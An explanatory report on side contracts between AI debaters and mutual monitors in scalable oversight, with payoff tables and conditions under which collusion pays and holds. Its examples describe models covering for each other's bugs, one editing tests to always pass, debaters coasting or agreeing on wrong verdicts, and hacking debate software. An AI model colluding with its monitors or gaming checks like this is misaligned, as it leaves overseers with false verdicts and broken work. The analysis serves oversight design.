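# Side contracts between AI debaters and mutual monitors in scalable oversight

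## What a side contract between AI overseers is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that produces a complete social science study. The study rests on many small choices about data and method, some of which may be bad in ways that nobody wrote a rule against. For instance, the agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to catch that by reading the finished study.

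*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) frames scalable oversight as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The usual response is to let AI systems help with the checking. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains that this help can come during training, by making honesty the model's best policy, or during use, by catching false statements or bad actions.

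Several scalable oversight schemes set AI systems against each other. The overseer is the person or body that sets the rules and rewards and wants correct verdicts and sound work. It relies on each system to expose the faults of another. But the systems may do better by agreeing among themselves than by doing the jobs the overseer gave them. A side contract is an agreement of this kind, made outside the overseer's rules.

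### Three schemes and their rewards

In debate, two AI systems (the debaters) argue over a question before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. For example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Debaters are rewarded only for winning, so one's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The scheme rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

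Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning of its words. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When challenged, it lists 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range and 5 and 7 for the upper, counting 5 twice because it uses "between" to include 5 in both ranges. Under cross-examination, the opponent can ask a separate copy of the debater what "between" means and show the judge the answer. That copy cannot communicate with the one in the debate, so it cannot pick whichever meaning suits the argument. Debaters are still rewarded for winning, not for truthful answers as such. The questioner gains by showing a contradiction, and the side being questioned loses.

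In the simplest scheme, one model checks another's work. An actor writes the code or the proof, and a monitor reports flaws to the overseer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at OpenAI that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Rewards vary more here than in debate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an actor to write mathematical proofs and rewarded it with the monitor's score for the proof (with a weight of 0.76) plus a reward for assessing its own proof accurately (0.24). The monitor earned 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score for a proof and s is the reference score, multiplied by a score for whether the flaws it listed were real. The actor therefore gained if the monitor scored its proof too high, but doing so lowered the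 monitor's own reward. In *RLAC* (2025), the actor and the monitor, called a critic, are opponents. The critic names a requirement that the actor's text probably violates, and an outside validator checks whether it does. By contrast, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a reward that gives the critic 1 if the actor's revision improves on the first draft, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. A critic trained on that reward shares an interest with the actor even without a side contract.

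### A favour and its return

Suppose a company runs two models, each of which writes code and reviews the other's. On Monday the first model submits a payment routine that can refund the same order twice. The second model finds the flaw. Reporting it would earn the reviewer a small reward and lose the author a large one, but the reviewer files a clean review. On Thursday the second model submits a program after editing the tests so that they always pass, and the first model approves it. Each model has given up the small reward for reporting a flaw and kept the large reward for its own code, and the company has two broken programs that passed review.

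An AI's stake is what it would lose if its work were reported. Two AIs that monitor each other both gain by agreeing not to report, because each one's stake exceeds its reward for reporting. Jean Tirole's theory of supervisors and agents starts from the same situation among people.

Debaters can trade in the same way, by not challenging a false claim. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about an image in which a debater may reveal a single pixel to the judge. If a debater could refute its opponent by revealing a pixel but doesn't, the judge may take its silence as an admission that the opponent is telling the truth. So if two debaters agree not to refute each other, the judge in effect has only one adviser. Researchers call a setup with one adviser consultancy and use it as a baseline for debate. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews, judges were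 less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured how much better a model scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than a judge that heard no arguments. They used only 100 school mathematics questions and one small judge model, so the ranking is tentative, but it gives some idea of how much is lost when debaters only pretend to oppose each other.

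### Deals, tacit deals and shared mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Economists and lawyers generally use "collusion" more narrowly, to mean secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, with price-fixing as the standard case. The paper's broader definition does not require intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm, and it covers systems whose interests coincide from the start. A side contract is narrower than AI collusion in this broad sense, because the parties act jointly and share a gain that the prescribed behaviour would not have given them.

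A side contract is explicit if the parties communicate to reach it and tacit if they do not. Petrol pricing in Germany is probably an example of the tacit kind. After many stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. They also warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit may not apply to AI systems, which can communicate in ways very unlike ours.

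Two models with similar training may overlook the same bug without either gaining from it. This is a shared error, not a side contract. Either way, the overseer ends up with the same wrong answer, but the remedy differs. A larger reward for reporting can break up a side contract, but it doesn't help with a flaw the monitor can't detect.

A side contract and a shared blind spot are hard to tell apart from outside. OpenAI's code author and code reviewer, for example, are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model, and after 53% of its comments on human changes. When they cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its detection of known bugs fell faster on the model's code than on human code. Shared blind spots, leniency or a difference between the two sets of bugs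 could each produce that pattern. Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but concede that there is no clean direct measurement of whether the model learns to avoid its own checks.

The training of DeepSeekMath-V2 raises a related worry. Human experts supplied the reference scores at first, but in the last two rounds an automated process built from the models' own analyses replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automated scores agreed well with expert judgement. Where they did not, a blind spot the models shared would have entered the scores meant to correct it.

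### What the systems could trade

A payoff is a number used to rank outcomes for one party. Payoffs for people are often measured in money, but an AI system's payoff could be measured in several ways, so a designer has to say which one a calculation uses.

The most obvious payoff is training reward, the score a training process uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. A model in use after training may receive no such score, so its payoff then has to mean whatever its training left it disposed to bring about. The payoff could also be resources, such as computing time, a budget or wider permissions, or favours in later tasks, as in the story of the two reviewers. A system may also prefer some outcome in the world, or some use of the conversation itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and stay within the task while the transcript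 still discloses information it should not. A reward for winning does not change the payoff a debater may get from such a disclosure.

A transfer moves payoff from one party to another. A model normally cannot hand over its training reward, because the overseer's software issues it. It can only act to raise the other model's score or pass on a resource it controls, and some of the value is usually lost. The transfer efficiency, k, is the fraction of what one party gives up that reaches the other. At k = 1 nothing is lost, as with cash. At k = 0.5 half is lost, perhaps because the favour comes in a task where it is worth less. At k = 0 neither party can compensate the other.

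### Whether models have preferences to trade on

All this assumes that some outcomes are better or worse for the systems, and researchers disagree about how far that is true of current models.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them work on the one they chose. When the choice was between a short and a long version of the same job, the models tended to pick the short one more often for tedious jobs, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. All 20 also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Checking another system's work can be tedious, and its results are often unwelcome. A monitor with these dispositions might therefore benefit from an agreement to check less carefully, though the experiment did not offer the models one.

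In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) question whether a model's preferences act as incentives. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of choices not used in the fitting. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The outcome was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, both versions were written for the same good cause, but only one followed a direct exhortation to do well. That version won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could notice.

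The two results are compatible, since choosing between tasks is different from working harder for a promised consequence. Zhou and Ackerman's test is closer to a side contract, because a bribe is also a promise. It is evidence against the idea that one present-day model could get another to stay silent by promising some distant good. It is little evidence about training reward, which shapes behaviour whether or not the model cares about it. In their data, when success would fund a harmful cause, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. Consequences could therefore make the models do worse work even where they didn't make them do better work. This matters for side contracts because a monitor that keeps quiet about a flaw is doing worse work.

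Economic analysis of side contracts doesn't require settling whether AI systems really have preferences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, distinguish a literal reading, on which an AI system's preferences are its rewards, from an as-if reading. On the as-if reading, if a system's choices are coherent and stable, an analyst can describe them as though the system were maximising some utility function, and "preference" is shorthand for that pattern of choices. If training has led two models to let each other's flaws through, the damage is the same whether or not the models want anything.

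The as-if reading holds only under certain conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats them as restrictions to test on each model, since nothing in the architecture guarantees them. One condition is that a model should give the same probability to two labels for the same option. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the list, and the researchers had to correct for this. A payoff table for a particular pair of models is therefore a hypothesis about them.

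### Three standards for a set of rules

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, since it is best for a party whatever the others do.

Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob either shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to pursue. Suppose a claim holds if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice reports that two-thirds do when at most half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random among the papers she counts as support, he finds a misreported one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, and repeated runs make it very unlikely that she goes uncaught.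 But the guarantee covers each debater's choices separately, and it assumes that Bob would rather expose Alice's false reports than ignore them.

A side contract normally can't benefit both AI debaters, because debate is a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to the same total whatever the parties do. The joint gain, meaning the most by which the parties' summed payoff can rise above what the prescribed behaviour gives them, is therefore zero. This holds only while winning is all that counts. Irving and colleagues worried that a capable debater might hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. A favour owed from another task would have a similar but milder effect.

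Three standards guard against different kinds of departure. Rules are individually incentive-compatible if no system gains by departing from honest play while the others stay honest. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can move to a jointly better agreement that would itself hold without enforcement. Rules are collusion-proof if no group gains by a side contract, even one it can enforce.

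The two code reviewers, A and B, illustrate the difference. Each has a flaw in its own work. A reviewer gains 1 for reporting the other's flaw and loses 3 if its own flaw is reported. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| **A stays silent** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each get 1 more by reporting, whatever the other does, so the rules are individually incentive-compatible. They are not collusion-proof, because mutual silence raises the combined payoff from −4 to 0. Honest reporting is still coalition-proof here, because each side gains 1 by breaking a pact of silence that nothing enforces.

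Raising the reward for a report to 3 makes the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so no pact, enforceable or not, can produce a joint gain. But a reward that high tempts the AIs to invent flaws.

Coalition-proofness can fail too. Suppose two monitors review the same faulty program. Each receives a reward of 2 if their verdicts agree and nothing if they differ, and reporting the flaw takes effort that lowers a monitor's payoff by 1. If both report the flaw, each nets 1, and a monitor that alone switches to silence gets 0. If both pass the program, each gets 2, and a monitor that alone reports the flaw gets −1. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the monitors can move together to both passing the program, an equilibrium that gives each a higher payoff and needs no enforcement.

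The choice between the two group standards depends on whether AI systems can make binding commitments. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that an AI system might show another some of its code or written reasoning, and so make a commitment credible in a way that people rarely can. It lists two open problems: how to prevent collusion between agents and a monitoring system, and which notion of equilibrium suits AI systems. Until someone settles the second question, relying on coalition-proofness alone is risky.

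### The order of work

A designer first lists the AIs' payoffs, including those from outside the scheme, and calculates how much the AIs could jointly gain from a deal. If the gain is zero, a deal wouldn't benefit them, though the list of payoffs may be incomplete. If it is positive, the designer checks whether the AIs could keep a deal, which depends on whether each can see what the other did and whether they will meet again. The designer then tries to set the rewards so that a deal would bring no joint gain. Rewards are seldom enough, so the designer also makes deals harder to strike by limiting what the AIs can tell each other, and checks that they would actually carry out any punishment the scheme relies on. Finally, the designer tests the scheme, and may well have to start again because the payoffs in the first calculation were only a guess about what the AIs act on.

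## Calculating whether a profitable deal exists

Once the designer has written down each AI system's payoff for every combination of actions the systems could take, checking whether a deal would leave them better off takes little more than addition.

### Listing the payoffs

A system's full payoff is its reward, minus the disutility of its effort, plus any value it places on the outcome. Bergemann and colleagues use a similar sum, in which each agent receives the overseer's reward plus the value it places on the result, and the human has a separate payoff. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a debater's payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses, Ψ measures another aim the debater pursues through the debate, and λ is the weight of that aim relative to winning. A designer who counts only the reward assumes that λ and the disutility of effort are both zero.

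The designer can easily work out how much weight to give effort if training penalises it, for instance through a penalty on long answers. Otherwise the designer has to estimate that weight from behaviour, such as the tendency Wang and colleagues found to pick shorter versions of tedious jobs. The estimate will be rough, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several values.

### The formula

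Take two systems and let h stand for the behaviour the overseer prescribes. A joint plan, s, is any combination of things the two could do, including h. If U₁(s) and U₂(s) are their payoffs under plan s, the joint gain is

G = maxₛ [U₁(s) + U₂(s)] − [U₁(h) + U₂(h)]

The first term is the highest total the two can reach under any plan, and the second is their total under prescribed play. For a larger group, the designer adds every member's payoff to both terms. G is never negative, because h is one of the plans.

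*Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2018) gives the example of an auction in which two bidders are willing to pay 10 and 9 for an item. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both bid honestly, the winner pays 9 for something worth 10, so the payoffs are 1 and 0. If the second bidder instead bids 1, the winner's payoff rises to 9, and so does the total. A bid of 0 would raise the total to 10, which is 9 more than under honest bidding, so G is 9. Yet neither bidder can gain by misreporting on their own.

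Mihalák and colleagues call a set of rules bribeproof if no pair of agents can raise its total payoff by having one member bribe the other to misreport. The rules are strongly bribeproof if the total cannot rise even when both misreport. Strong bribeproofness therefore means G is zero for every pair, as long as agents can only misreport.

### When a deal pays

If the systems can enforce a deal and make transfers without loss (k = 1), a profitable deal exists if and only if some other plan gives the group a higher total payoff than prescribed play.

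To see why, suppose first that G is positive. The two systems can follow the plan with the highest total and use transfers to give each its payoff from prescribed play plus half of G. These amounts add up to exactly what the plan produces, so the transfers are feasible and both systems gain. In the auction, the second bidder bids 0 and the winner pays it 4.5, so the winner ends up with 5.5 instead of 1, and the second bidder with 4.5 instead of 0.

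If a deal makes both systems better off, their total payoff must rise. Transfers only move payoff from one system to the other, so the rise must come from the plan, which means G is positive.

The argument works only if payoffs are in a common unit. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explicitly assumes, in its model of side payments, that outcomes have a dollar value and that both players value dollars alike. Each player proposes a deal. If the proposals match, the players in effect give a trusted third party control of their actions, and one pays the other. Otherwise, each takes a backup action.

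A similar condition underlies the Coase theorem, the result in economics that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) shows that the proof relies on the absence of a wealth effect, meaning that a transfer is worth the same to a party however much it already has.

Parties may be able to find the efficient plan without anyone arranging it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proves that players who commit in turn to small side payments can reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. Jackson and Wilkie had shown that one round of unlimited commitments is not always enough to reach an efficient outcome. The newer proof assumes the players know each other's payoffs.

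*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) proves a related result for learning agents. If they can sign a rich enough range of binding contracts, they maximize their total payoff in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. In experiments, agents that learned separately reached such equilibria. Both papers present these results as good news because, in the settings they study, a higher total payoff is the goal. For an overseer, the results are a warning that systems able to make commitments may well find whatever joint gain the rules allow.

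Without transfers, fewer deals work, because each system must gain directly from the same plan, so that U₁(s) > U₁(h) and U₂(s) > U₂(h). The auction deal fails because the second bidder gets nothing whether it bids 9 or 0. With lossy transfers, the condition is less strict than this but stricter than with lossless transfers. If one system gains g from a plan and the other loses l, the deal is profitable only if k × g > l.

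### Why constant-sum payoffs leave nothing to share

Suppose U₁(s) + U₂(s) equals the same number, C, under every plan. Then the highest total and the total under prescribed play are both C, so G = C − C = 0, with or without transfers.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum game, with C = 0, and later versions keep the sum constant. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's expected payoff is the probability P that the judge accepts its claim, and the other's is 1 − P. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. A verifier computes a score from the exchange, and one debater gets that score and the other its negative.

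Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on rewards of this kind. As the solver, the model answered a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it attacked the answer. A weaker judge model voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the rest, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

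G is zero whenever no other plan gives a higher total payoff than prescribed play, even if payoffs are not constant-sum. Kenton and colleagues also penalised critiques that ran over a word limit, and replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 if its hidden reasoning was not in the required format. The total could therefore fall below 1 but never exceed it, and two debaters who followed the rules got a total of 1. Penalties like these create a joint gain only if honest play sometimes incurs them. For example, under a 100-word limit, a critic that needs 130 words to explain a subtle error incurs a penalty that a critic with nothing to report avoids.

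### Two debaters who would both rather coast

Payoffs can fail to be constant-sum even though rewards are, most simply because effort reduces a debater's payoff. In this invented example, two debaters argue a question. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and working hard subtracts 0.1 from a debater's payoff. If both work hard or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works hard, it wins nine times in ten.

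Each debater's expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if both work and 0.5 if both coast. If only one works, its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its opponent's is 0.1. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B works | B coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| **A coasts** | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The debaters' total payoff is 0.8 if both work, 0.9 if one works and 1 if neither does, so G = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each debater gains 0.1 from the deal without any transfers, so the rules are not collusion-proof. They are still individually incentive-compatible, because each debater does better by working whatever the other does. It gets 0.4 instead of 0.1 if its opponent works, and 0.8 instead of 0.5 if its opponent coasts.

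Raising the prize does not change the debaters' joint gain from coasting. With a prize of W, each debater expects W/2 − 0.1 if both work and W/2 if both coast. Coasting therefore gains them 0.1 each, or 0.2 jointly, for any value of W.

A bigger prize increases the temptation to cheat on the deal. A debater that promises to coast and then works gets 0.9W − 0.1 instead of 0.5W, a gain of 0.4W − 0.1. That gain is 0.3 when the prize is 1 and 3.9 when it is 10. It matters only if the debaters can't enforce their deal. The overseer still needs a prize of more than 0.25, because below that a debater would coast without any deal.

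### A shared interest in a false verdict

Debaters may also care what the verdict is. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters that know the right answer to a question and a human who doesn't. A debater gets 1 if the human selects it as the winner, plus ε if the human ends up with the right answer. If ε is negative, the debater would rather the human got the answer wrong.

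The debaters answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer and picks a winner at random. If they disagree, they present evidence for several rounds. The human then accepts the answer that looks most likely, and one of the debaters that gave it wins.

There is always exactly one winner, so the rewards for winning add up to 1, but the debaters' interests in the verdict can add up to any amount. With two debaters and an ε of −0.1, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if both give the right answer and 0.5 if both give the same wrong one. These are the same payoffs as for working and coasting in the effort example, so G is again 0.2. If n debaters share the interest, a deal to give the wrong answer gains them n × |ε| in total.

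Without a deal, both debaters would still answer correctly, provided the truth is slightly easier to support with evidence than the falsehood. If the first debater gave the wrong answer, the second could give the right one, win, and get 0.9 instead of 0.5.

With three debaters, the outcome flips. The side with more debaters now presents more evidence and wins. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win and would share the prize with one other debater either way, so it chooses the wrong answer because it dislikes a right verdict. The earlier debaters foresee this, and all three give the wrong answer without any side contract. Sornwanee proves that every even number of debaters gives the same result as two, and every odd number the same result as three, assuming two possible answers, a small ε and enough rounds.

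In the reverse case, the debaters slightly prefer a right verdict, but the falsehood is slightly easier to support. Both debaters then give the wrong answer, even though their total would be highest if both gave the right one. G, measured from honest play, is zero. So a zero joint gain rules out a profitable deal, but it doesn't guarantee that each system will be honest when acting alone, which the designer has to check separately.

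The debaters may also share an interest in what the transcript discloses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even if a debater discloses only a little in each round, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If both debaters value the disclosure, their joint gain grows with the length of the debate.

Training on a constant-sum reward may weaken such interests. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, which meant defending the solver when it was wrong. By the end of training, the solver had learned to ignore its instruction, and its best accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate with the same judge. But the critic still invented flaws, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An aim acquired through training could be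 harder to remove than one from a prompt.

### Draws and aborted rounds

A draw keeps the debaters' total reward constant only if each receives half the prize. If each receives more, they gain by arranging draws, and if each receives less, they gain by avoiding whatever might lead to one.

The forum post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* gives an example of the second problem. A debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the chances were even beforehand, and pointing out the flaw raises the debater's chance to 0.55 if the judge is not confused. If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0.5, the debater expects 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 from speaking up, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from staying quiet. If confusion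 means that both sides lose, it expects only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 from speaking up, so it does better to stay quiet. In that case, speaking up would also reduce the debaters' combined expected payoff from 1 to 0.9, so hiding the flaw has a joint gain of 0.1.

Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs, which did no better than training the solver against the judge with no critic. They didn't test whether the debaters were arranging draws, so the result could have other explanations.

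Aborted rounds raise the same issue. If an abort cancels the round and neither side is rewarded, a debater has a reason to let a false claim pass. The cross-examination protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* avoids this. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other may abort if it thinks a report is wrong. After an abort, the judge estimates only the disputed probability, by sampling it directly, and rules for whichever side was right. Since an abort always produces a winner, the rewards still add up to 1.

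### Risk and differing beliefs

A risk-averse debater prefers a certain half of the prize to an even chance of all or nothing. Suppose its payoff is the square root of its reward. An even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.5 to it, while a certain 0.5 is worth about 0.71. Two such debaters both gain by agreeing to split the prize, even though the total prize is constant. The wealth effect from the Coase theorem applies here and makes adding up payoffs unreliable, so it is safer to check directly whether some plan leaves both debaters better off.

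Training a model to maximise average reward would not obviously make it risk-averse about reward, but a deployed system managing a fixed budget might be. Averaging several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the risk and therefore the gain from splitting the reward.

Debaters with opposed interests can also gain from a deal if they disagree about the facts. The discussion under *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* includes an example in which one person thinks a piece of food is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. Similarly, two debaters could agree to let one disputed claim decide the whole debate. If one is 80% sure that the claim is true and the other is 70% sure that it is false, their expected rewards add up to 1.5. Copies of the same model would probably rarely disagree this much.

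### Parties outside the sum

Payoffs that are constant-sum between two monitors or debaters may no longer be constant-sum once a third party joins the deal. The most obvious third party is the system whose work is under review, or whoever profits from that work.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents buy and sell services, and evaluators must approve the work before the seller is paid. Suppose a seller would gain g from getting bad work approved and has to bribe t evaluators. Each evaluator posts a bond of b, which it loses with probability q if it approves bad work. The bribes must cover the expected losses, t × q × b, so the deal is unprofitable if b is greater than g/(tq). With a gain of 30, three evaluators and an even chance of losing the bond, each bond must be above 20 to make the deal unprofitable. In this model the evaluators gain nothing from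 a false approval except the bribe, so a designer who counted only their payoffs, and not the seller's gain, would miss the deal.

Sun and colleagues also assume that forfeited bonds leave the colluding group. If one colluder's bond went to another colluder, the group would lose nothing overall, so the bond would not deter collusion.

### The party left out

Efficiency in this calculation covers only the combined payoff of the parties to the deal, which excludes the overseer's. In the auction, cutting the second bid from 9 to 1 gives the bidders 8 more between them and the seller 8 less. In the effort example, coasting raises the debaters' combined payoff by 0.2. If hard work by both sides would make the verdict worth 5 more to the overseer, coasting lowers the combined payoff of the debaters and the overseer by 4.8.

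A side contract excludes the overseer, who may not know that it exists. If the overseer could join the bargaining, then by the logic of the Coase theorem it would reward the debaters for working.

One response is to give the debaters the overseer's interests. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a collaborative debate in which both debaters have the same payoff, equal to how much a message reveals about the right answer beyond what the question and earlier messages reveal. If an overseer could measure that, deals would be harmless, because the best plan for the debaters would also give the overseer the most information. However, the overseer doesn't know the right answer and has to rely on a judge's score, and two debaters rewarded by the same score would both gain from misleading the judge. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues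 instead that rewards have to be fully adversarial if a debate is meant to check an AI's answer.

Even rewards that make agents compete can leave them a joint gain. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a scheme in which two agents can see a true value that the human can't, and the human wants each agent to choose an action equal to that value. The agents are biased in opposite directions, and each loses the squared distance between its action and the action it prefers. Their rewards depend only on the difference between the two actions. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these rewards produce a single equilibrium, in which the designer can bring both actions as close to the true value as desired.

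The proof concerns what each agent does on its own. If both agents shift their actions by the same amount, the difference between those actions doesn't change and neither do the rewards. Suppose the first agent would like to overshoot the truth by 3 and the second to undershoot it by 1. When both choose the truth, they lose 9 and 1, or 10 in total. When both overshoot by 1, they lose 4 each, or 8 in total, so the joint gain is about 2. The first agent gains 5 and the second loses 3, so the second would agree only with a transfer, which makes the deal profitable for both if k is above 0.6. The human's loss, the sum of the two squared errors, rises from almost nothing to 2.

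Removing every joint gain is hard when agents have private interests in the outcome. Mihalák and colleagues note that in many settings the only bribeproof rules are those that return the same outcome whatever the agents report, which would be useless for oversight. They find exceptions in a narrow class of problems where each agent's cost per unit of work is one of two known values. In these problems, paying every agent the same amount per unit, halfway between the two costs, is bribeproof if no agent's report can change another agent's workload more than its own.

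## Judging whether a deal could be kept

A deal that would increase the parties' combined payoff may still fail, because each party may be tempted to cheat. In the effort example, two debaters gain a combined 0.2 if both coast instead of working hard. But a debater that promises to coast and then works hard while the other coasts gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Each therefore has a reason to break the promise and to expect the other to break it.

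### Deals that hold without enforcement

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so an agreement lasts only if nobody wants to break it afterwards. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) restates the resulting standard in terms of self-enforcing moves. Any move by a single player is self-enforcing. A joint move by a group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could gain by a further self-enforcing move. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing move that makes all its members better off.

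With two players, a joint move that neither wants to break is an equilibrium, so the designer only has to look for another equilibrium that both players prefer. The effort example has no other equilibrium, because working is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Honest work is therefore coalition-proof, even though the debaters would jointly gain 0.2 by coasting.

The effort example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Cooperating here means coasting, so the overseer wants both debaters to defect.

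Robert Aumann had earlier proposed a stricter standard, strong Nash equilibrium, which requires that no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together, whether or not the change would last. Honest work fails this test because both debaters would gain 0.1 by coasting. Moreno and Wooders consider the standard too strong, since a plan that either player would abandon shouldn't count against an equilibrium. Neither standard accounts for side payments, which can make a plan that benefits only one party worthwhile for both.

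A cautious designer should aim for collusion-proof rules, which hold up even if the systems can enforce a deal. Coalition-proofness is a weaker guarantee that depends on the particular game. In the effort example, honest work is coalition-proof if the debaters meet once, choose separately and can't make binding agreements. But AI systems may meet thousands of times, inspect each other before acting, or be copies of one model. Each of these changes the game and can make coasting an equilibrium. Coalition-proofness is still worth having where the designer can't reduce the joint gain from a deal to zero, but the designer then has to check each of these ways a deal could hold.

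### Repeated debates

Debaters that expect to meet again can punish cheating. Suppose each agrees to coast as long as the other does, and both return to working hard permanently once either cheats. (A later section covers whether they would carry out that threat.) The discount factor, δ, is the weight a debater gives to the next debate relative to the current one. It combines how much the debater values later rewards with the chance that the two meet again.

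Keeping the deal is worth 0.5 per debate. Cheating brings 0.8 once and 0.4 in every debate afterwards, which gives a weighted average of (1 − δ) × 0.8 + δ × 0.4. The deal holds if 0.5 is at least as large as that average, which means

δ ≥ (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75

The numerator is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is the difference between a successful betrayal and the punishment for it.

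With a prize of 5, each debater gets 2.5 if both coast, 2.4 if both work, and 4.4 by cheating. The threshold for δ rises to (4.4 − 2.5)/(4.4 − 2.4) = 0.95. For any prize W large enough to make debaters work at all, the threshold is 1 − 0.25/W. If δ is just the chance of another debate, the pair must expect at least 4W debates in total for the deal to hold.

| Prize | Lowest δ at which the deal holds | Expected number of debates |
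|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 40 |

A larger prize therefore helps against a deal that only repetition holds together.

These thresholds assume that a debater notices cheating at once. If it sees only who won, a single loss is weak evidence of cheating, because it would lose half the time even if its partner were coasting. Five losses in a row have a probability of about 3% if the partner is coasting and 59% if the partner is working. If a debater can cheat for five debates before the punishment starts, the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.75, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.94.

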